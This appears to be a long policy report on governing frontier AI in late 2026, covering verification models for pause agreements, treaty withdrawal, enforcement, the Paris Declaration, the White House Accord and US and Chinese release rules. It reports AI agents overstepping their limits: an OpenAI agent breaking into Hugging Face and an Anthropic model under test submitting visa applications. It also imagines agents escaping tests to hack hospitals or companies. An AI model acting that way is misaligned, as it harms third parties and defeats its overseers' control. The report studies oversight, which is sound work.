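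Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. The paper calls this figure speculative. Even if it is right, inspectors would still read files on scientists' work computers and question them about their ideas, which many democracies would resist. A rule that covered only release would not need such measures.

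### Why an agreement has a deadline

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time there would be to detect a breach and respond to it. In the paper's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their models more capable for 36 months, but continue their safety research. The time available is how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement.

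In a simple version of the model, the follower's own research closes the initial gap G at a constant speed a, and copying from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. The follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. If its own research closes 3.4% of the initial gap each month and copying closes 13.2% of what remains, it catches up in about 12 months. It would take six months at the initial combined speed, but copying slows as the gap shrinks.

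Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can work faster. In the earlier example, tripling the hidden site's chips would cut the run from 289 days to 96. In the full model, a country catches up in 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts two years later, although the gap between the two countries' models is the same in each case.

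Whether the follower cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival races gets 0.6. If inspectors find the breach in time, the other country starts developing again and the cheater gets only 1. If the chance of this is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which is less than 2.5 once p is above about 32%. Checks that miss most breaches can therefore still deter a country that weighs its chances. At that threshold, however, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

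If inspectors make findings at a constant rate of m per month, their chance of catching a breach within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32% chance, mw must be about 0.383. That requires a rate of 0.032 if countries have 12 months to respond, and about twice that, 0.067, if they have 5.7 months. Gan sets the cost for each country at 27 × m. An agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond. The time to catch up falls below 6.9 months in month 19 of the pause, and from then on the necessary checks cost more than the agreement's advantage over a race.

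| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The response takes one month to organise | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Checks cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Checks cost twice as much | It can never hold |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can never hold |

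Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of checks to illustrate the argument, so these months are not forecasts, and they change a great deal with the assumptions. If a race is as dangerous as in the scenario that supplies the model's other figures, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also treats any overtaking as decisive, even though in the main example the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after the pause ends. The cost of checks leaves out the risk that inspections expose secrets, which may be what governments fear most.

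The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. It means negotiators cannot keep the same inspection schedule for years. They would have to plan for more frequent checks, make the checks cheaper, or slow the growth in chips as well.

### Leaving openly

A country that no longer wants to be bound can also leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with a party that wants to leave early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a party withdraw if it explains which extraordinary events have forced it to, but the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

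Finke proposes that an AI agreement should run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely resuming development. These might include progress on specific safety problems, as judged by a council of experts. Because governments may be reluctant to let experts decide when they can resume development, each could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

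Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how long a data centre takes to build. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the parties and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at once could be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Under the Vienna Convention's default of at least twelve months, that party could fall behind while waiting to withdraw.

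Short notice is a disadvantage for the countries that stay, but they are still better off than if the departing country had cheated. In Gan's main example, a follower that leaves after two years and respects the limit during its notice period gives the leader four months' warning plus nearly six months of catch-up time. A follower that cheats gives the leader only the catch-up time, and the leader may not notice the breach at first. Negotiators therefore have good reason not to make leaving so difficult that cheating secretly looks easier.

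### Who would act against a large state

Researchers have written much less about punishing breaches than about detecting them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave punishment out of their analysis. If AI inspectors followed the nuclear model, they would report a breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. Finke expects such powers to face only minor material penalties, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Damage to their reputations would matter most if they still needed other countries' trade.

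Trade measures work better against countries that import their chips. If computing power doubles every six months elsewhere, then after a year a country that receives no new chips will have a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. But it keeps its existing chips, and the delay may be too short if it is already close to a dangerous capability. Against the United States or China, the same measure would have less effect and cost more. American companies design most of the chips, China makes some of its own, and both countries could retaliate against a smaller supplier.

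A more drastic idea is to build the punishment into AI chips. Each country would hold a digital key that the other's chips need to keep working, and could stop them by withholding it. No such system exists, and a government would worry that a rival might withhold its key during an unrelated crisis, such as a dispute over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement action. This would reduce the danger of abuse but could let an ally of the offender block the action.

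In Gan's model, the victim punishes a breach by resuming its own development. This needs no permission, but it ends the agreement. A rule on release allows a milder response, because the other parties can ban the offending model from their markets while keeping their own developers under the rule. Like European fines, a ban would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away.

### Shared tests and incident reports

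Governments could start with agreements that set no limits but make later ones easier to check. One option is mutual recognition of tests, in which each country accepts results from the others' approved testers. Countries already do this for some chemicals and medicines. For frontier models, they would first have to agree on the test and who may carry it out. A tester in one country would then examine a model, record its fingerprint and send the results to the others. Each government would still decide whether to allow the release.

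If five countries each want four weeks of tests and do them one after another, a developer waits 20 weeks. If the countries accept each other's results, it waits four, so it loses less by testing properly. But developers will look for the most lenient tester. To guard against this, other countries could repeat some of the tests without warning. If they repeat one in ten at random and a tester wrongly passes 20 models, there is an 88% chance that they will recheck at least one of those models.

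Governments could also start by agreeing to share incident reports. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, European officials had to ask the company whether the breach had affected anyone in the EU. Under a reporting agreement, the American government would pass on that information within a set number of days. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

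The same study calls for comparable tests and for checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Huawei as well as researchers from Cambridge and the French organisation SaferAI. That suggests some common ground between Chinese and Western experts, though the study does not represent the views of any contributor or country and does not cover military uses.

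Two articles on the legal website Just Security apply similar ideas to the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for both countries. This can hold only if each country can see what the other does, because in a single round without checks, each does better by racing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) address this condition, arguing that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their approach would restrict the two countries much less than MIRI's draft, which would stop most frontier training.

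### A country that does not want to take part

Critics object that none of these lighter schemes can bind an unwilling state. A country can refuse to join, or report only small incidents. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, replies that a pact can work without trust.

The rules against money laundering suggest how an AI agreement could be enforced. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members that includes the United States and China, sets these rules without a treaty. Its members send experts to examine one another's controls, and it publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then look more closely at customers from those countries or turn them away, so a government that dislikes the rules may still follow them to keep its businesses connected to the world's banks. An AI agreement could work similarly if chip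 sellers, cloud companies and insurers treated developers from a listed country as a higher risk.

Inspections can deal with distrust between countries that both want an agreement, but to move a country that does not want one, the others must control something it needs. Most countries need foreign chips or access to the most capable models, so a list could put real pressure on them. The United States needs much less from other countries, and China is trying to reach the same position. North Korea has been on the task force's list for years and has not changed course.

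## September to December 2026: what governments agreed to

In the autumn of 2026, governments that wanted common rules on frontier models relied on persuasion. Between 21 September and 9 November they issued a joint appeal, invited AI developers to address the UN Security Council and signed a declaration in Paris. Meanwhile, the United States and China agreed to talk to each other about AI. None of this created a legal duty to test a frontier model or hold one back.

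### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In mid-September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was discussing AI with leaders of other countries. According to *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (Digi.no, 2026), he argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to companies, governments and UN members. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

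A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission as signatories, and others could still join. Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore had signed by then, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Few of the signatory countries host a frontier developer, so their leaders were mostly asking companies based elsewhere to change what they do.

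The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signatories do not promise to do so. This matters less in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most advanced models. Eight of the original 20 countries are EU members. The other twelve could pass a similar law for their own markets without waiting for other countries.

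The Call says governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The access recommendation addresses the complaint that limits on AI protect the countries already ahead, and it probably made the Call easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

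The request to UN members is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. It is to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A government could meet this request by discussing the idea, without creating an institution. Stubb went further in his own comments, encouraging UN members to act so that such institutions would exist (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

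Even if such institutions existed, their strongest power would be to call a meeting. Suppose an American developer finds that its new model can hack into power stations, which crosses an agreed threshold. The institution must first learn this from the developer, the US government or its own evaluators. It then invites governments to meet, but only the United States can order the developer to wait. The model could reach customers before the governments meet. The meeting would still be an improvement on June, when other governments had no part in the decision about Fable 5.

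The Call contains no request for a slowdown. Støre came closer to requesting one in the Finnish announcement, where he said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that keeps them under human control.

### The developers at the Security Council

France chaired the UN Security Council that month and convened a meeting on AI on 23 September. The speakers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agent had broken into in July. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

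All four wanted companies and governments to share more about AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast reporting, a system for classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and critical infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

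Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. A trace of the July break-in would let other companies check whether the same method works against them, but it could also show attackers how to repeat it. Somebody would have to decide who receives a trace and how long victims get to repair their systems before it is shared.

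Beyond incidents, the speakers had different priorities. Altman argued that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This requirement would apply earlier than a rule on release. Bengio wanted agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Amodei recommended starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

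A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be the easiest of these to sign, but it would change the least on its own. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited states from developing biological weapons since 1975, whatever tools they use. But the Convention has no inspectors, and a new ban would have the same weakness unless states also accepted the verification that Amodei proposed.

The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies a share of the technology's benefits.

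China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique", and urged countries to promote open-source models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight as such, as long as it takes place within the UN. That makes China more open to talks than the United States. But a rule on release would be hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

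Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the developers, who he said were warning that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to rest on consensus between governments.

Besides holding discussions, the Security Council can require states to pass laws. In 2004 it ordered every UN member to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and the order needed no treaty or ratifications. The Council could in principle use the same power to require states to make developers test frontier models. Each state would then write and enforce its own law.

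But such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. All five supported the 2004 resolution because none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. A rule on frontier models would restrict the companies that the United States and China are counting on to stay ahead. After Kratsios's speech, an American veto seemed almost certain.

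In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls that week for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow. Within days, the United States and China took one small practical step outside the UN.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

President Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the fact sheet that the White House published afterwards. The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

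China's foreign ministry published a single page that was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both governments confirmed the incident channel, but the White House also said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Most people use that term for a system far more capable than any human. If it now covers every AI product, a "super intelligence incident" could be anything from a faulty chatbot to an agent that has taken over a power grid.

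Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Both governments would clearly want to talk if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Shanghai hospital's computers, because Chinese officials might otherwise take the break-in for a deliberate attack and retaliate. The channel is probably most valuable for preventing that mistake.

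Other cases are harder. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to rob an American bank, Beijing could call it an ordinary crime. And if an American developer discovered before release that its model could shut down power grids, no incident would have happened yet. A warning would be most useful then, but the US government would be reluctant to tell its main rival what the model can do. The channel is therefore likely to carry news of damage already done, when it is too late to affect the release.

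Some people have compared it to the direct line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That line put no limit on weapons. The two governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests that summer, but they had been negotiating since 1958, so the line deserves little credit for the ban.

ABC News quotes a Chinese analyst, Wang Zichen, who thinks regular contact between officials could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy between two leaders. But ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved, and the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned.

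### The Paris Declaration

Macron had promised at Évian that democracies would set common standards for frontier models. On 9 November he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They produced a text that his office published as the "Paris Call" and the Dutch government as the "Paris Declaration".

The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch version also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian version lists the same nine,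 Japan's Sakana AI and four civil-society signatories, including Bengio's research organisation LawZero.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris, but the United States did not, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Germany and 14 others of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control in September are also missing from the Dutch list.

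The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. This could make results much easier to compare. For example, if one institute reports that a model completed 12 hacking tasks and another reports 20, readers need to know how many tasks each institute set. If the first set 15 and the second set 100, the success rates are 80% and 20%.

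It is somewhat unclear how far checking should go. The French copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The word is missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy, though the three copies otherwise open in the same terms.

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They make a weaker promise on outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies that already let outsiders examine their models will continue to do so, but others could argue that they have no existing arrangement to follow.

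The commitment on shutdown is more specific. Developers will build in ways to restrict, pause or shut down the models "within their control", including during training and internal use, which most laws barely cover. However, developers have not promised to use these controls, and the declaration sets no level of danger at which they must. The commitment does not cover published weights, because they are outside the developer's control. The developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open models, and want to address it without losing the models' benefits.

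The Paris declaration cites the Seoul commitments of 2024 but is a step back from them because it omits their central promise to withhold a model that is too risky. Five of the nine companies had signed that promise.

The wording on incidents gets weaker as it gets closer to imposing a duty. The signatories are "committed to" information sharing and early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of exploring whether a joint arrangement would be useful and how broad it should be. The governments made one firmer promise, to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting serious risks, which each government can do without waiting for the others.

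Suppose another OpenAI agent escaped from a test in December 2026 and broke into a company in Oslo. OpenAI should be able to shut the agent down, since the commitment covers internal use. But the declaration sets no deadline for OpenAI to tell the victim or the Norwegian government. California's law would require OpenAI to report the break-in to state officials within 15 days if it met the law's definition of a serious incident. Norway might still have to ask OpenAI what had happened, as the European Commission did in the summer.

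### Standards left to national authorities

In the declaration's strongest sentence, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life. Those authorities are to oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators.

That sentence depends entirely on what the national authority has decided. If one country requires ten weeks of outside tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and another requires only a published summary of the developer's own tests, a developer in each country can comply strictly with its own country's rules and release its model. If a country has set no standard, its developers have nothing to comply with. The common evaluation framework might reveal the difference between countries, but it would not oblige the more lenient one to change its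 rules.

The declaration also does not settle which country's authority has jurisdiction when a developer trains a model in one country and sells it in another. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home authority is American, and the federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises such as the White House Accord of 29 September. In Europe, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. It is not a national authority, though France, Finland and the Netherlands presumably meant the declaration to include it.

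The word "recognized" is more promising because it allows an authority to accept standards written by another country or an expert body. A small state like Sierra Leone would not have to write its own. If several governments recognized the same standard, they would have a common rule without a treaty. They could start with the testing guidance from the network of AI institutes, whose role the declaration acknowledges.

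The policymakers also recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A hospital attacked with the help of a foreign model could benefit from such a law. Each country would again have to pass its own, and the declaration sets no date for doing so.

According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA's objection is fair about releases, because a developer that broke every promise in the declaration would face no penalty under it. But a stricter text would probably have attracted fewer companies, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all accepted this one. Comparable test results would also help any government that later wants to write a binding rule.

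### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Miliband told the Security Council that controlling AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. Britain still intended to take AI standards to the G20 after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

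In early December this was still an aim, with no agreed text. The plan leaves open what the standards would require before a release, who would check that developers comply and whether anyone could punish a breach.

The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada, so such an agreement among its members would cover nearly every important developer. The G20 is also much smaller than the UN. In the New Delhi example, a sentence had a 6% chance of being accepted by all 90 governments. With the G20's 21 members, the same sentence would have a 53% chance.

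The G20's members are not equally willing. Eight of its 19 countries appear on the Call's list of 21 September or the Dutch list of 10 November. The other eleven include the United States, China, India and Russia, and the G20 works by consensus. Kratsios had already rejected a new global structure, so Britain would have to persuade the United States to change its position or settle for something the United States does not regard as a constraint.

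The G20 has two precedents to draw on. In 2019 its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles, which all the members could accept because they were general and not binding. Ten years earlier, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders had created the Financial Stability Board to help prevent another one. The board coordinates financial rules and reviews how members apply them, but national regulators enforce them. A similar board for frontier models could compare countries' tests and publish its findings on those that fell behind. It would suit governments that want to keep enforcement at home. But in 2009 the United States had just suffered a financial crisis and wanted other countries to tighten their rules too.

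The table compares the four initiatives as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Parties | Duty before release | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, as of 22 September | None; asks companies to accept mandatory tests | Independent evaluators; perhaps a future institution | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | United States and China | None | Nobody; each side decides what to report | None |
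| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies, as of 10 November | Meet whatever standards national authorities set or recognise | National authorities, with independent evaluators | None, unless national law provides one |
| Britain's G20 plan, for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

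## September to December 2026: the United States and China set their own rules

The national standards that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to meet are American, and the main one for frontier models is a voluntary text of about a page. A wider agreement would also depend on domestic rules, because the United States and China host most frontier developers. If other governments agreed on a release rule, those developers would have to meet it only to sell abroad, and blocking a release at home would still require an American or Chinese rule.

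### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls what is apparently the same text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

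*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting on 4 August had already produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, but that the government annoyed smaller developers by keeping its rules private. The accord is at least public, so other countries can compare it with their own rules.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. If a model in training starts probing computers outside its test environment, the company's monitoring, the first layer, should detect this. An internal team then checks that the alarm worked and that somebody fixed the fault. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether these controls work, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

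None of the four layers requires the company to stop the training or hold the model back. All six companies had already promised in the Seoul commitments to do so under certain conditions.

The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

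An auditor needs a standard to audit against, but each company writes its own standards, which are not due until a month after it hires the auditor. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing.

### Who audits

Two companies that each hire an auditor on 30 December would both meet the deadline, however different their audits are. One might give its auditor the same access to its models that its own staff have for four months and publish the results, while the other might pay a firm that helped design its controls to check whether employees have completed their safety training.

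Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord's main gap is that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without such rules, careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly.

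Both pieces come from people who sell audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the history of accounting supports their argument. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that proved badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either measure. Anthropic's own proposal in June was stricter because it would have assigned evaluators to developers.

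### What follows a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, so a company that misses a deadline faces no fine under it.

Other laws might still apply to some broken promises. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. A developer that advertised an audit it never had could face a similar case. The board committee may also matter more than it seems, because several of the companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a central risk to the business. Directors who have received an auditor's report cannot easily claim they weren't warned.

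The task force has made threats too. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The order against Fable 5 in June showed that the government can stop a model when it wants to. But that power has no connection to the accord, so the government could issue an order against a developer that kept all four promises, or take no action against one that broke them all.

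### Supporters and critics

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the text only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it leaves room for innovation, including in safety.

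Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself, because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. His objection fits the two-developer game, because the accord adds no penalty for early release. Published audits could help by showing each developer how careful its rivals are, but each company's auditors report to its own board.

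The supporters' best argument is speed. The companies had concrete dates within ten weeks of signing, and anyone can check in January whether they have hired auditors. However, the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could make these promises legally binding but has not. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September without reaching the House floor. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another AI bill.

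By early December there were three major proposals on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block a dangerous model.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
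| Before release | Evaluation; government may block | Developer needs approval | Evaluation; government may block |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Licences for advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The difference between requiring approval and only being able to block matters most when the regulator can't examine every model. Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year and the regulator can examine 12. The other eight have to wait if each model needs approval, but go on sale unexamined if the regulator can only block. Requiring approval is therefore safer, but it lets an understaffed office delay harmless products, and a president could use it to punish a company he dislikes.

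Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June the administration decided which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. A law would at least require officials to follow a known procedure for such decisions.

The SAFE AI Act draft extends furthest beyond the decision to release a model. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have owed Hugging Face compensation for the July break-in. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the tasks that leading systems can complete could become about 6 to 23 times as long, at the pace cited by the UN's scientific panel. The other two bills would also face some delay, because a new regulator has to recruit staff and choose its tests before it can judge a model.

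All three leave stronger state laws such as California's SB 53 in force, which is a recent change. The original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would find one national rule easier to follow, though it could weaken supervision if the federal regulator had too little money.

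None of the three is law or likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The next Congress can take up the same texts, but Trump promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle" the technology. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican backer, Maloy.

For other governments, these bills may matter more than any declaration. If the United States refused to approve a model, that would probably keep it from customers everywhere, as the order against Fable 5 did. The power to refuse would also let an American president promise in a negotiation that no model would be approved without passing an agreed test. Without such a law, the president could offer only the developers' voluntary promises or export rules that may not cover access to a model.

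### What China requires before a release

China already requires something close to the approval that the MONITOR Act would introduce, but mainly to prevent different dangers. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials test the model, and the company waits for them to accept the filing before launching the service. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 services.

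Under a technical standard from 2024, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable for it to pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

The standard lists 31 types of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. It mentions biological weapons and self-copying models only as longer-term risks that developers should watch. A model could therefore pass comfortably and still be very good at hacking into banks' computer systems.

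The Measures also exclude companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, such as those that use it only internally or sell services only to foreigners. A Chinese developer could therefore release a model abroad without ever submitting it for approval at home.

Even so, China has a regulator that can hold back a release, and its companies are used to waiting for approval. If Beijing agreed to test whether models help people make biological weapons, it could add the test to an existing procedure. The United States has far more of the frontier models but no general procedure of this kind.

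### The draft export controls

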